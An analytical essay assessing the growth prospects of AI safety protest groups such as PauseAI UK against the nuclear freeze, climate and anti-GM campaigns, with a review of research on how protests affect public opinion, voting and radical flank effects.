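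That ranking depends on using different rules to date the start of different movements. If AI safety activism starts when it first attracted mass interest, the other movements should too. The freeze would then start with the Vermont town meetings of March 1982, three months before at least half a million people demonstrated in New York. Fridays for Future would start in early 2019, about two months before its first worldwide strike. AI safety activism is again far behind both.

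The opposite approach is to include each movement's earlier history. The freeze campaign belonged to an American peace movement at least as old as SANE, which was founded in 1957. The Central Park rally came 25 years after that, and by this measure three and a half years of small AI protests would not be discouraging. But SANE drew its first big crowd much sooner, when about 20,000 people came to its rally at Madison Square Garden in May 1960, two and a half years after it was founded. That is around 110 for every million Americans at the time, eight times the rate of the November march in London.

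Extinction Rebellion grew more slowly than its official start date suggests. Its founders had worked together in Rising Up! since 2016, so the protests of October 2019 came after at least 33 months of organising, not 11. Over a similar period, PauseAI reached 300 people in London, compared with possibly 20,000 for Extinction Rebellion. Counting from the earlier date reduces the ratio between them from about 1,000 to about 67. Using consistent start dates can therefore make the gap look much smaller, but AI safety activism is still behind.

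### The movements that nobody uses as benchmarks

People compare PauseAI with the freeze campaign, Extinction Rebellion and Fridays for Future because those movements became large. This is selection bias, because the cases were chosen for the same outcome that a campaigner wants to predict. Suppose that 1,000 groups each hold a protest with 20 people, and that five of them later fill a capital city with protesters. Someone who studies only those five will conclude that small protests lead to big ones, even though 995 of the 1,000 did not.

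The bias can also make a new movement look worse than it is. Most protest groups probably never bring 1,000 people onto the streets, so PauseAI UK may be well ahead of the typical group of its age even though it trails the three most famous ones by a factor of hundreds. Donors can judge whether it is doing well by comparing it with typical groups, but to judge whether it is likely to become a mass movement, they need to know how many of the groups that reached 1,000 people went on to reach 100,000.

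To calculate that share, someone would have to list protest groups when they were founded and follow them all, including those that folded. Few such lists exist, partly because groups that fold after a few meetings leave little record. The sociologist William Gamson came closer than most with a sample of 53 American protest groups that emerged between 1800 and 1945. About half of them won some of what they wanted. But his groups had all left enough records for historians to find them, and winning concessions is a different outcome from drawing huge crowds.

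The histories of the benchmark movements contain some of the missing failures. The activists behind Extinction Rebellion ran other campaigns under Rising Up! that are now largely forgotten. CND had only a few thousand members for much of the time between its two peaks. Insulate Britain blocked motorways but didn't become a mass movement, and Transformer reports that the group declared its direct action had not achieved its goals. These cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that experienced organisers and a well-known cause are not enough to ensure growth.

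Other campaigns won without mass marches, including the one against genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe. In the mid-1980s most Europeans had barely heard of GM crops, and Europe had almost no rules on them until 1990. The crisis over mad cow disease and the arrival of GM crops made news in March 1996, followed by Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997. Neither mad cow disease nor Dolly had anything to do with the safety of GM food, but press coverage of the technology grew and became more hostile. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain.

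Restrictions on GM crops followed quickly. Several countries banned GM crops in 1997 even though the European Union had approved them. Iceland, a British supermarket chain, dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and the other big chains followed by the spring of 1999. That June, five governments refused to approve any new GM crops, which helped halt approvals across the European Union for several years. By 2018, farmers were growing GM crops on about 0.1 million hectares in Europe and more than 70 million in the United States.

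The protests behind this were mostly small. Activists dressed as superheroes took over the offices of Monsanto, the leading GM seed company, and others stripped at the World Food Summit. Some destroyed experimental crops, often in secret, to make trials more expensive. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. No march against GM crops in the late 1990s seems to have drawn tens of thousands of people, so anyone judging the campaign by crowd size in 1999 would have called it a failure, even though it won that year.

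The campaign against GM crops had advantages that PauseAI lacks. Green parties that agreed with it were in government in several countries, and one country could ban a crop without waiting for the rest. Friends of the Earth and other large organisations could put pressure on supermarkets, whose customers gained almost nothing from GM food and could easily buy something else. AI has many uses that people value, and a ban in one European country would not stop an American company from training a more powerful system. GM crops are also a selected case, which shows that a campaign can win with small crowds but not how often that happens.

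Miller's preferred example is the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined work in Parliament with growing popular support. He told Transformer it had been "very successful, very quickly" in changing the public's mind. The campaign still took 20 years, from the founding of its committee in 1787 to Parliament's ban on the trade in 1807. When the committee was as old as PauseAI is now, the ban was more than 16 years away. PauseAI is not late by this benchmark, but a 20-year campaign is little comfort to people who expect dangerous AI within a few years.

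### Scientific consensus

Critics of the climate comparison object that Extinction Rebellion and Fridays for Future could point to a scientific consensus, while AI researchers disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction. In surveys, these researchers' typical estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is around 10 percent, but their answers vary enormously. The critics think AI activists are copying the tactics of a movement whose science was settled decades earlier, and that passers-by will take them for cranks.

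Supporters of protest reply that AI is roughly where climate science was in 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that warming had begun. They argue that campaigning helps a consensus form by making an issue matter and challenging what industry says about it. The writer Erik Hoel argued similarly in 2023, in a passage Transformer quotes, that activism was the right response to climate change in 1970 even though nobody had a complete plan for solving it. Some also argue that the public need not wait for researchers to agree on the size of the risk from AI, because no regulator would let an airline fly with even a 1 percent chance of killing everyone on board.

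The history of the older movements only partly supports the critics. Experts disagreed sharply over whether a nuclear freeze would make war less likely, but the freeze still won referendums. The campaign against GM crops succeeded although most scientists did not think GM food was dangerous to eat. Evidently a movement can grow without expert consensus, so growth is no evidence that its members are right. Lack of consensus probably matters more for a movement's credibility with officials and journalists than for its growth. Foot reports that when AI companies' own staff warned of extinction in September 2026, some sceptics suspected a marketing ploy.

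### Inherited organisations

All three older movements could draw on existing institutions or on people persuaded by earlier campaigns, while AI safety activism started with much less. Many of the people who had worried longest about AI worked in research or policy and had little interest in marching. Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, has said those who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer. This may explain part of the slow start, which would make comparison with the freeze campaign's first two years unfair.

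The difference narrowed in 2026. Mad Youth Organise, another campaign group, joined the February march in London, and Green Christian, an environmental group, announced its support for the December one in *March Against The Machines* (2026). It asked people of faith to attend and cited Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, on protecting the human person in the age of AI. Mills reports that Duncan McCann, head of technology at the Good Law Project, a legal campaign group, also took part. But Green Christian asked for democratic oversight and regulation of AI, and its announcement didn't mention a pause or extinction, whereas the churches and unions that backed the older campaign had endorsed the freeze itself.

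Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab doubts that the groups opposed to AI have enough in common. She told Transformer that the climate movement's many organisations could disagree about tactics because they all wanted to slow and reverse global warming. Screenwriters worried about their contracts, residents fighting a data centre and researchers worried about extinction have no shared goal, though she thinks regular meetings might help them find one. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, expects the larger groups' bad arguments, for example about how much water data centres use, to drown out the AI safety campaigners. If he is right, drawing on existing organisations would make protests larger without increasing support for a pause.

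### Felt harm

A related objection is that people protest about things that are already hurting them. By 2018 many people had lived through heatwaves and floods they associated with climate change, while an AI catastrophe is still a prediction. Pull The Plug builds its case on present harms for this reason. PauseAI UK uses them more cautiously. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes job losses and killer robots as a "stepping stone" towards confronting extinction risk, because people can picture them more easily. Research by Social Change Lab, which Transformer saw before publication, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat.

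The freeze campaign is the best evidence that fear of a future event can draw large crowds, since its supporters feared a nuclear war that had never happened. Opponents of GM crops also had no proven injuries to point to. In both cases, something in the news had made the danger seem close, and the news of September 2026 seems to have done the same for PauseAI UK.

Miller also thinks that AI campaigners ask less of the public than climate campaigners do. He told Foot that they want only to stop companies from developing the next generation of AI, not to stop people from using energy. People could keep the AI tools they already have. The losses would fall first on AI companies and their investors, but also on anyone who would have benefited from a better system, such as a patient waiting for a new drug. Those losses are harder to notice than a higher fuel bill, so the public would probably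 resist AI campaigners' demands less than those of climate campaigners.

### Whether AI progress will do the recruiting

Miller expects many of PauseAI UK's recruits to join because of progress in AI. He writes in *One year of PauseAI UK* that this progress turns AI companies into "our most effective marketing tool", because people who become worried can easily find PauseAI online. Alarm about Reagan also drew people to the freeze campaign, but he could ease it by changing his language and offering a missile shield. To ease alarm about AI, the companies would have to stop making progress, which is what PauseAI wants.

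The record supports a weaker version of this claim. AI improved rapidly from 2023 onwards, but PauseAI's London protests did not grow at first. When Miller began spending most of his time on PauseAI UK in early 2025, its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. The surge came only in September 2026, when a few alarming stories appeared together. Better AI may make such stories more frequent, but people seem to join because of the stories, and their timing is hard to predict. If so, long flat periods and sudden jumps would be normal, and a smooth doubling time is the wrong model.

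If growth comes in jumps, much depends on whether a group is ready for them. PauseAI UK has built an online platform, Catalyse, that gives volunteers a list of actions and a route to larger projects. The standard jobs of its local groups are giving a ready-made talk, lobbying local politicians, and bringing people to protests. Extinction Rebellion's founders prepared in a similar way by giving talks around Britain before their launch. Activists founded chapters soon afterwards, which gave people places to meet after the burst of publicity. PauseAI UK's November march is a weaker result, since few of September's new supporters can have joined it. A better test will be how many of those supporters are still volunteering in the spring of 2027, and how many new local groups they have formed by then.

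## Polls, panel surveys and natural experiments on public opinion

### What Americans thought of a nuclear freeze

Most Americans supported a nuclear freeze before the campaign was well known. Support in national polls usually stood between 70 and 80 percent from 1981 to 1984, and it changed little as the campaign grew from a few town votes to the crowd in Central Park and then declined. The organisers seem mostly to have turned an existing opinion into votes, signatures and crowds. This fits the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1982 Chicago Council Survey*, in which the public's foreign policy attitudes were broadly the same as in 1978, despite the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and Reagan's election.

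Support depended on the wording of the question. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* reported a national poll that asked about an "immediate, verifiable freeze on the testing, production, and deployment of nuclear weapons". Among people who were not evangelical Christians, 75 percent were in favour and 16 percent against. Among evangelicals, 60 percent were in favour, 18 percent were against and 22 percent had no opinion. Excluding people with no opinion, support was 77 percent among evangelicals and 82 percent among everyone else, so evangelicals were less sure of their views but only slightly more opposed. The word "verifiable" probably increased support, because people could assume that the Soviet Union would be unable to cheat. New Jersey's 1982 ballot question, reprinted in Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, gave a similar assurance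 by specifying a "mutual" freeze, and it passed easily in every county.

Pollsters got very different answers when they removed these assurances. In a New York Times/CBS News poll of May 1982, 72 percent of Americans favoured a freeze, but majorities opposed one that would leave the Soviet Union somewhat stronger or let either side cheat without being caught. Opponents of the freeze used such results against it. *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), published the day after the November referendums, conceded that the idea had appealed to many voters but argued that Americans had for two decades consistently opposed any agreement that left their country inferior or relied on the Soviet Union to police itself. Wanting a mutual freeze was compatible with rejecting a one-sided one, but voters' support depended on whether the Soviet Union could be trusted or monitored, and the administration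 could cast doubt on both.

Many people who wanted a freeze were also content with Reagan. In the poll that Christianity Today reported, only 26 percent of evangelicals disapproved of how he was dealing with nuclear arms, so more than half of those who favoured a freeze did not disapprove, even though he opposed it. After the November 1982 votes, Time reported that 39 percent of Americans agreed with Reagan that foreign Communists had "duped" the movement's leaders. If about 70 percent favoured a freeze, at least 9 percent must have held both views. Such loosely held support was unlikely to decide a presidential election, and it did not decide the 1984 election.

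Fear of nuclear war rose and fell with the movement more closely than support for a freeze did. Powell's master's thesis on nuclear fear in the 1980s reports that the public's sense that war was imminent peaked in 1982, the same year as the crowds. It was already falling in November 1983, when a huge television audience watched *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the United States. It is unclear from the polls whether the campaign spread the fear or grew because of it. They do suggest that steady support of 70 percent is a poor guide to how many people will turn out to protest.

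### The environment as a national priority

The polling company YouGov regularly asks people in Britain to choose the three most important issues facing the country. *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom* (Kenward and Brick, 2024) reports that the share choosing the environment rose from roughly 17 percent just before Extinction Rebellion's April 2019 protests to roughly 27 percent afterwards. The Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026) gives the later figure as 29 percent. The fund pays for climate protest, so it has an interest in showing a larger effect, but the two-point difference could be due to the use of a different week's poll.

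The British figure fell when the pandemic arrived in 2020, then reached a new high around the UN climate summit in Glasgow in November 2021, so summits as well as protests can raise the issue's salience. General concern was much steadier. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* describes British concern about climate change as consistently high from 2021 to 2025.

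Salience changed even more in Germany. *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting* (Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues, 2024) uses surveys in which people name the country's most pressing problems. About 4 percent mentioned the environment in a typical year between 2000 and 2018. During 2019 the share jumped from around 10 percent to almost 60 percent. Yet 81 percent of Germans had already said in 2015 that they were at least somewhat concerned about climate change, so the jump must mostly reflect a change in priorities among people who were already concerned.

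The protests may not fully explain these jumps, although the timing fits well. Kenward and Brick think that Extinction Rebellion was mainly responsible for the British one, because it coincided with the April protests and not with a large school strike. But in the same fortnight the BBC broadcast a widely watched David Attenborough documentary on climate change, and Greta Thunberg spoke in Parliament. Rising concern can also lead to protest, because people who have become more worried are more likely to march. Holz and co-authors at the economic research institute DIW Berlin reported in 2026 that concern about the climate in Germany had been growing since 2013, five years before the first school strike.

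A third possibility is that the same news both worries the public and brings out protesters. Streyczek (2025), in *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support*, found signs of this in Germany. Environmental concern and support for the Green Party rose briefly one or two days before protests by Last Generation, a group that blocked roads. Almost all the increase came from people who followed the news daily and already had a preferred party. The group rarely announced its blockades in advance, so people were probably not reacting to the protests.

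To try to deal with these problems, some researchers use panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly. Others look for natural experiments, in which an accident of timing or place determines who is exposed to a protest, much as random assignment would in a laboratory.

### A panel survey of Extinction Rebellion's April protests

For Kenward and Brick's study, the polling company Deltapoll surveyed 832 British adults shortly before the April 2019 protests or just after they began. It surveyed 540 of them again during the protests and 442 a third time in late May and early June. The share who had heard of Extinction Rebellion rose from 9 percent to 48 percent during the protests and 50 percent afterwards.

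The effects on opinion were much smaller. The table gives the changes between the first and third surveys in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers differ. An increase in spread means opinions moved further apart.

| Opinion | Change in average | Change in spread |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about the environment | +0.16* | +0.08 |
| Dissatisfaction with government action | +0.01 | −0.05 |
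| Willingness to take part in activism | −0.05 | +0.18* |
| Support for disruptive protest | +0.15 | +0.36* |
| Support for a citizens' assembly | +0.16 | +0.25 |

An asterisk (*) marks a statistically significant change. Kenward and Brick weighted the answers to match the population when calculating the size of each change but not when testing its significance, so two changes of the same size can differ in significance.

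An increase of 0.16 standard deviations would move someone of average concern from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Concern rose without becoming more polarized, but people became more divided over disruptive protest. On average, the protests did not make people more willing to join in.

Kenward and Brick are cautious about attributing the rise in concern to the protests. If the protests had caused it, one would expect a larger rise among the 250 people who had learned of Extinction Rebellion by the second survey than among the 223 who still had not heard of it. They found no such difference, perhaps because people had noticed the disruption without learning the group's name.

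The researchers also ran an experiment with another 1,441 people on the first two days of the protests. They randomly gave each person a BBC report, a Daily Mail article, a video made by Extinction Rebellion or, for comparison, a BBC item about Shakespeare's house. None of the three protest items increased participants' concern about the environment. Extinction Rebellion's video increased support for disruptive protest by 0.6 standard deviations but willingness to take part by only 0.1. The BBC report slightly increased support for disruption, and the Daily Mail article slightly reduced willingness to take part.

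Almost half the panel had dropped out by the third survey, and those who left may have included anyone the protests had put off. Extinction Rebellion paid for the study, and Kenward took part in the protests, though Brick did not. Kenward and Brick published most of their hypotheses before analysing the data, which limited their freedom to choose convenient results.

Kountouris and Williams provide an independent check in *Do protests influence environmental attitudes?* (2022). They used a large household survey that happened to be under way in April 2019 to compare people interviewed before the protests with people interviewed after them. Those interviewed afterwards were less likely to oppose green behaviour and policies, but also less willing to pay extra for environmentally friendly products. One explanation is that Extinction Rebellion blamed governments rather than shoppers. Kountouris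 and Williams found no change in how severe or imminent people thought the environmental crisis was. In both studies, the protests did not turn the public against environmental policy, but only Kenward and Brick found that people became more worried.

### German concern in the fortnight after a protest

Brehm and Gruhl (2024) applied the same method to many protests at once in *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*. They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews members of about 15,000 households every year. The interviews are spread over most of the year, so whether someone is interviewed just before or just after a protest is largely chance. They compared 24,535 answers from the two weeks on either side of 17 protest dates between 2016 and 2020. Some of the protests were Fridays for Future strikes, and others were blockades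 and occupations by Extinction Rebellion and Ende Gelände, a group opposed to coal mining.

The share of people concerned about climate change was 1.2 percentage points higher after a protest, with a margin of error from about 0.3 to 2.1 points. Lawful strikes raised concern by 1.0 points and civil disobedience by 1.6, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Concern did not fall significantly in any group the researchers examined, including people on the political right.

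A rise of 1.2 points means that if 810,000 out of a million people were concerned before the protest, 822,000 would be afterwards. The additional 12,000 are about one in 16 of the 190,000 who were unconcerned. Across Germany's roughly 70 million adults, the same effect would come to 840,000 people, with a margin of error from about 210,000 to almost 1.5 million. This is a large effect for a day's protest, but "concerned" includes anyone who chose the middle answer of three, and the researchers found no significant rise in the share with large concerns.

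The effect seems to have lasted for some weeks. Concern was still significantly higher 29 to 42 days after a protest, though very few interviews took place later than that without another protest in between. The protests can't all have produced lasting gains of 1.2 points, because seventeen such gains would add up to 20 points and only 19 percent of Germans were unconcerned to begin with. Either the gains faded or later protests achieved less. Brehm and Gruhl found evidence for the second explanation, since protests had smaller effects when concern was already high.

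The researchers tested their method by checking whether protests also seemed to change worries unrelated to climate. They found no significant change in eight of these, including immigration and job security, but worry about crime rose by 1.1 points, almost as much as concern about climate change. They suggest that blockades made people think about lawbreaking, or that one false positive is to be expected among so many tests. Either may be right, but the result is a reason not to rely too heavily on an effect of this size. They also counted a protest only if it had appeared on the evening news of one of Germany's two main public broadcasters, so their estimate applies to the minority of protests that reach a national audience.

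### Fridays for Future and the Green vote

Changing votes is a harder test for protest, because voters must weigh the climate against all other issues. Fabel and colleagues collected the dates and places of 3,906 climate protests in Germany in 2019. Nobody had reliable attendance figures for most of them, so they used mobile phone data to estimate how many more people than usual had travelled from each county to a place with a protest that day. They compared each county's estimated participation with the change in its Green vote in European, state and federal elections from 2019 to 2021.

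The Greens gained 0.76 percentage points more in counties where participation was one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between an average county and a very active one. This extra gain is about 5 percent of the party's average vote share of 15.4 percent (the paper's figure of 0.5 percent appears to be a slip). Turnout hardly changed, so most of the extra votes came from people who would otherwise have supported another party.

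Young people may protest most in places where support for the Greens is already rising. To separate the effect of protest from this trend, Fabel and colleagues used the weather on 15 March 2019, the day of the first worldwide strike. Rain kept some pupils at home, and counties with low turnout that day also had fewer protesters later in the year. Rain that morning should not otherwise affect an election months later, so if wetter counties then moved less towards the Greens, the likely reason is that fewer people had protested there.

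This method gave a smaller effect of 0.43 points, or 430 votes in a county of 100,000 voters. The margin of error runs from 7 to 850 votes, so the true effect could be close to zero. The rain also fell mainly in the south-east and west, regions that may have differed from the rest of Germany in other ways. The researchers adjusted for the usual rainfall on that date and for similarities between neighbouring counties, but a simpler version of the calculation gave no significant result. The study is good evidence that protest and Green gains went together, but weaker evidence of how much protest contributed to those gains.

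In *Repeated Exposure and Protest Outcomes*, Valentim instead compared the change in the Green vote in German areas that had seen Fridays for Future protests with the change in areas that had not. The difference is the effect of the protests, provided that the Green vote would otherwise have changed equally in both. Valentim found that the protests raised the Green vote, and that repeated protests raised it more. The Climate Emergency Fund puts his estimates at 2.16 percent for exposure to protest and roughly 0.5 percent for each additional protest, presumably meaning percentage points. These aren't directly comparable with Fabel and colleagues' 0.76, which measures the effect of more protesters rather than of having a protest at all. The main risk in his comparison is that places with protests, such as university towns, were moving towards the Greens faster anyway.

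Hussain, Shamsi and Sinha (2024), in *From Streets to Ballots*, also found that the school strikes helped Green parties in the 2019 European elections. Clean Energy Wire's *Fridays for Future protests influenced parents, benefitted Green Party in German elections* reports that the mobile phone study attributed only about 7 percent of the German Greens' gains from 2019 to 2021 to the protests.

Much of the effect may have come through families. In a survey of 76,563 people, Fabel and colleagues found that local protest made parents with children under 18 more likely to say they would switch to the Greens, but had no detectable effect on other adults. If pupils were persuading their parents at home, a movement of adults could hold equally large marches and win fewer votes. Where participation was one standard deviation higher, the 2019 increase in climate articles in local newspapers was also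 22 percent larger than average.

### What politicians said after protests

Protest might also work by changing what politicians talk about. Political scientists tested this in Britain by matching the dates and places of Fridays for Future protests to what 553 MPs said between the 2017 and 2019 elections. They searched about 2.4 million of the MPs' Twitter posts and 150,000 of their contributions in the House of Commons for mentions of climate change, then checked whether MPs raised the subject more than usual just after protests in their own constituencies.

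A local protest led MPs to post slightly more about climate on Twitter, with about 0.11 extra posts over that day and the next, or one for every nine protests. Most of the effect came on the day of the protest. The researchers found no effect in the Commons, even when they allowed a week for MPs to respond or looked only at days when Parliament was sitting. Posting is easy for an MP, whereas speaking time in the Commons is scarce and party managers influence how it is used.

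Yet MPs as a group talked about the climate far more during the strikes. Their climate posts rose from about 6 a day in 2017 and 2018 to 34 a day in 2019, and their mentions in the Commons from 1 a day to almost 4. The study cannot measure how much of this was due to protest, because it compares MPs with and without a protest nearby, so it would miss any effect that reached all of them through national news. The small local effect is thus a lower limit on the influence of the protests, and the national rise is a very generous upper limit.

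Studies elsewhere have found politicians more responsive. The Climate Emergency Fund's review cites Schürmann (2023), which found that German legislators with more Fridays for Future protests in their districts posted more about the climate and engaged more with climate policy in parliamentary debates. It also describes an experiment by Wouters and Walgrave (2017) in which Belgian politicians were shown fictional news reports about protests. The politicians moved towards the protesters' position, and moved most when the protest was large and its participants shared one message. The two London marches that Pull the Plug helped to organise, on 28 February and 5 December 2026, combined many different complaints about AI and would have done poorly on having a shared message.

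### Studies that found little or no effect

Published studies may overstate the effects of protest, because researchers tend to choose famous protests and a clear effect is easier to publish than none. Streyczek cites Gethin and Pons (2024), who studied major protests in recent American history and found that most failed to change public opinion. They suggest that the likely reason was a lack of media coverage.

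Streyczek's own results are less decisive. After 29 Last Generation protests in 2022, worry about the climate was 3.2 points higher in the affected areas than elsewhere, but the margin of error was about 9 points either way, so the true effect could be several times the size of the one Brehm and Gruhl found. Streyczek also compared places with and without a protest, so he would miss any effect of national television coverage. The 2022 protests are interesting here mainly because they were small. The median estimate was ten participants, fewer than at most of PauseAI's London protests, yet Last Generation became known across Germany by stopping traffic.

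In *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders*, Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) describe two experiments that tested whether learning the size of a protest persuades people. During a German national election, they told some participants how many people had joined big climate demonstrations. Those participants came to think the movement was more effective, but their views on the environment and their voting intentions did not change. This is a problem for campaigners who cite record turnout to win people over, though a large crowd may still encourage people who already agree to come next time.

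Other recent work is more favourable. For *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt and a co-author showed British adults news articles from a set of 100 about disruptive environmental protests. They drew the set at random from two years of mainstream coverage, giving more widely read articles a better chance of selection. This avoids a weakness of earlier experiments, in which researchers picked one or two articles themselves. The results are preliminary.

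Laura Thomas-Walters and colleagues at Yale provide the broadest summary in *The Impacts of Climate Activism* (2025), a review of 50 studies. They found strong evidence that activism moves public opinion and media coverage in its favour, though this varies with context and tactics, and more moderate evidence that it changes votes or what policymakers say. Commons Library's *The Impacts of Climate Activism*, a digest for campaigners, simplifies this to the message that climate activism "generally works". That is fair for the direction of the effects but leaves out their size. In the best studies of public opinion and voting, a wave of widely reported protest shifts opinion or votes by a point or two at most.

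### Support for slowing AI, and its priority

Opinion on AI in the United States looks much like opinion on the nuclear freeze. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 percent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. The Future of Life Institute, which has funded PauseAI, found in the same year that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built.

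Few of these people treated AI as a priority. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the most important problem facing the country, about 1 percent or fewer named anything to do with advancing technology. The German figures from before 2019 show a similar gap: about four in five people were concerned about climate change, but one in 25 called the environment a pressing problem. Both American polls predate the alarming news of September 2026, so they cannot show whether the rush of sign-ups to PauseAI UK was part of a wider change in the public's priorities.

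Support for slowing AI may also be as conditional as support for the freeze was. In Gallup's survey, almost 80 percent of Americans said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Combined with the share who favored safety rules even if they slowed development, this means at least 59 percent wanted both. A question about a pause that China would ignore makes respondents choose between the two, just as pollsters in 1982 separated support for a freeze from fear of Soviet cheating. PauseAI's proposal for an international agreement addresses the concern about rivals in principle, as the word "mutual" did for the freeze, but opponents can still argue that nobody could enforce it.

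The comparison fails on two points. Americans in 1982 had lived with nuclear weapons for decades and many expected a war, while far fewer Americans today had thought about superhuman AI before a pollster asked. The freeze campaign also asked millions of voters one fixed question, whereas "slowing AI" can mean anything from a safety test to a permanent ban. An 80 percent majority for rules therefore does not imply equal support for a pause.

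### How to measure the effect of an AI protest

All the studies of protest described above concern other causes, mostly the climate, and their results may not apply to AI. AI protests would also be harder to study because they are so small. Suppose that 60 percent of the public favours a pause and that a march raises this by 1.2 points, the effect Brehm and Gruhl found for protests covered on the national news. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, a pollster would need to survey about 26,000 people before the march and another 26,000 after it. Ordinary polls survey 1,000 or 2,000 people, and with 1,000 each time, a pollster could reliably detect only a rise of about six points or more.

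A rise in salience would be much easier to detect, because so few people name AI as a top problem. If the share rose from 1 to 3 percent, two polls of 1,000 people each would probably detect it. A rise in salience is also more plausible. Protest cannot do much to spread a view that four-fifths of people already hold, but it could persuade some of them to care more about it.

The timing of AI protests makes their effect on public opinion hard to measure. PauseAI UK demonstrated at Downing Street in September 2026 during a run of frightening stories, so any poll taken that week would have measured the effects of the stories and the protest together. A march fixed months in advance, such as PauseAI UK's on 21 November, is a better subject, provided that no large AI story breaks in the same fortnight. Researchers could also copy Kenward and Brick's experiment and show randomly chosen people real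 coverage of an AI march. This would show how the coverage affects people who see it, but not how many people see any. For a crowd of 1,000 in London, the size of that audience may limit the march's influence more than the coverage's effect on each viewer.

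## Experiments and field studies on radical flank effects

Protest can also change what people think of groups that had no part in it, as in the radical flank effect. AI safety activism has had a radical flank since 2024, when Stop AI's founders broke with PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. Stop AI's actions could make PauseAI look reasonable (a positive effect) or make people think worse of it (a negative effect).

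### Donations to the civil rights movement

The American sociologist Herbert Haines published the first systematic study of radical flank effects, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, in 1988. To test the common belief that militant Black groups had provoked a white backlash and set back the whole cause, he gathered figures on how much money seven civil rights organisations received between 1952 and 1970 from outside donors, including individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and the government. He ranked the seven from the moderate National Urban League to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), which he considered the most radical.

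The moderates' outside income began to rise in 1957, and the movement's total rose sharply in the 1960s. After 1965, outside income generally fell for SNCC and the Congress of Racial Equality, the two most radical groups Haines studied. He concluded that white donors had responded to the radicals by funding the moderates. He made a similar argument about Congress, which passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis. Both laws met demands that moderate groups had been making for years.

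In *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of Haines's book, Morgan (1990) points out that 46 percent of the income figures are estimates or missing. Haines's argument relies partly on the Black Panthers and the Black Muslims, but neither is among the seven organisations in his data. The moderates' income also started to rise three years before SNCC existed, so SNCC cannot have started the trend. Donors may instead have given more because civil rights was constantly in the news, or because they had watched police attack peaceful marchers.

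Money is also only one kind of support. Omar Wasow compared thousands of American counties in the 1960s and 1970s and found that voters near violent protests moved towards the Republicans, while nonviolent protest helped the Democrats. His findings and Haines's could both be true, since riots may have brought moderate groups more donations while costing their political allies votes. William Gamson's sample of American protest groups doesn't support Haines either, since a group was no more likely to succeed when a more militant organisation was pursuing the same interests.

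### Contrast and association

Psychologists have two opposing explanations for how radicals might affect moderates. The first is contrast. Someone who has just read about protesters damaging property may find a lawful march more reasonable by comparison. People like to think of themselves as reasonable, so they identify more easily with a group that looks reasonable, and then support it.

The second is association, which psychologists call assimilation. People who dislike what the radicals did may blame everyone who shares their cause, which gives opponents a reason to encourage the association and moderates a reason to resist it. In a dispute within the Texas women's movement, moderates publicly distanced themselves from the radicals, which helped them win over politicians. Deana Rohlinger found that moderate anti-abortion groups could benefit from other groups' extreme rhetoric, but had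 to distance themselves when those groups turned violent.

Radicals can also affect moderates without changing public opinion. A government may negotiate with the moderates to end a crisis that the radicals created, or it may crack down on both groups. Experiments on the public cannot detect either response.

### What happened when researchers varied the tactics

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with American participants, the first on animal rights with 1,116 people and the second on climate with 1,656. Each participant read about two invented groups in turn. The researchers varied the first group, but everyone read the same description of the second, which was always moderate.

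The researchers varied the first group's demands and tactics separately. In the climate experiment, the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged oil companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The researchers assigned the four resulting versions at random. In the animal rights experiment, the radical tactics included blocking traffic and, in some cases, advocating violence against farmers.

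| First group's demands and tactics | Support for the moderate animal rights group (7-point scale) | Support for the moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demands, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate demands, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demands, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical demands, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

On average, radical tactics by one group raised support for a more moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 in the animal rights experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the climate experiment. Both increases are about 0.14 standard deviations, slightly less than the rise in environmental concern that Kenward and Brick measured around Extinction Rebellion's April 2019 protests. Radical tactics also made people a little more willing to sign the moderate climate group's petition or attend its events. Radical demands did not significantly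 change support for the moderate group in either experiment.

The radicals lost much more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, four times the moderates' gain. Support for the wider cause did not change. Radical tactics did not reduce participants' willingness to eat less meat, for instance, or their support for climate policies.

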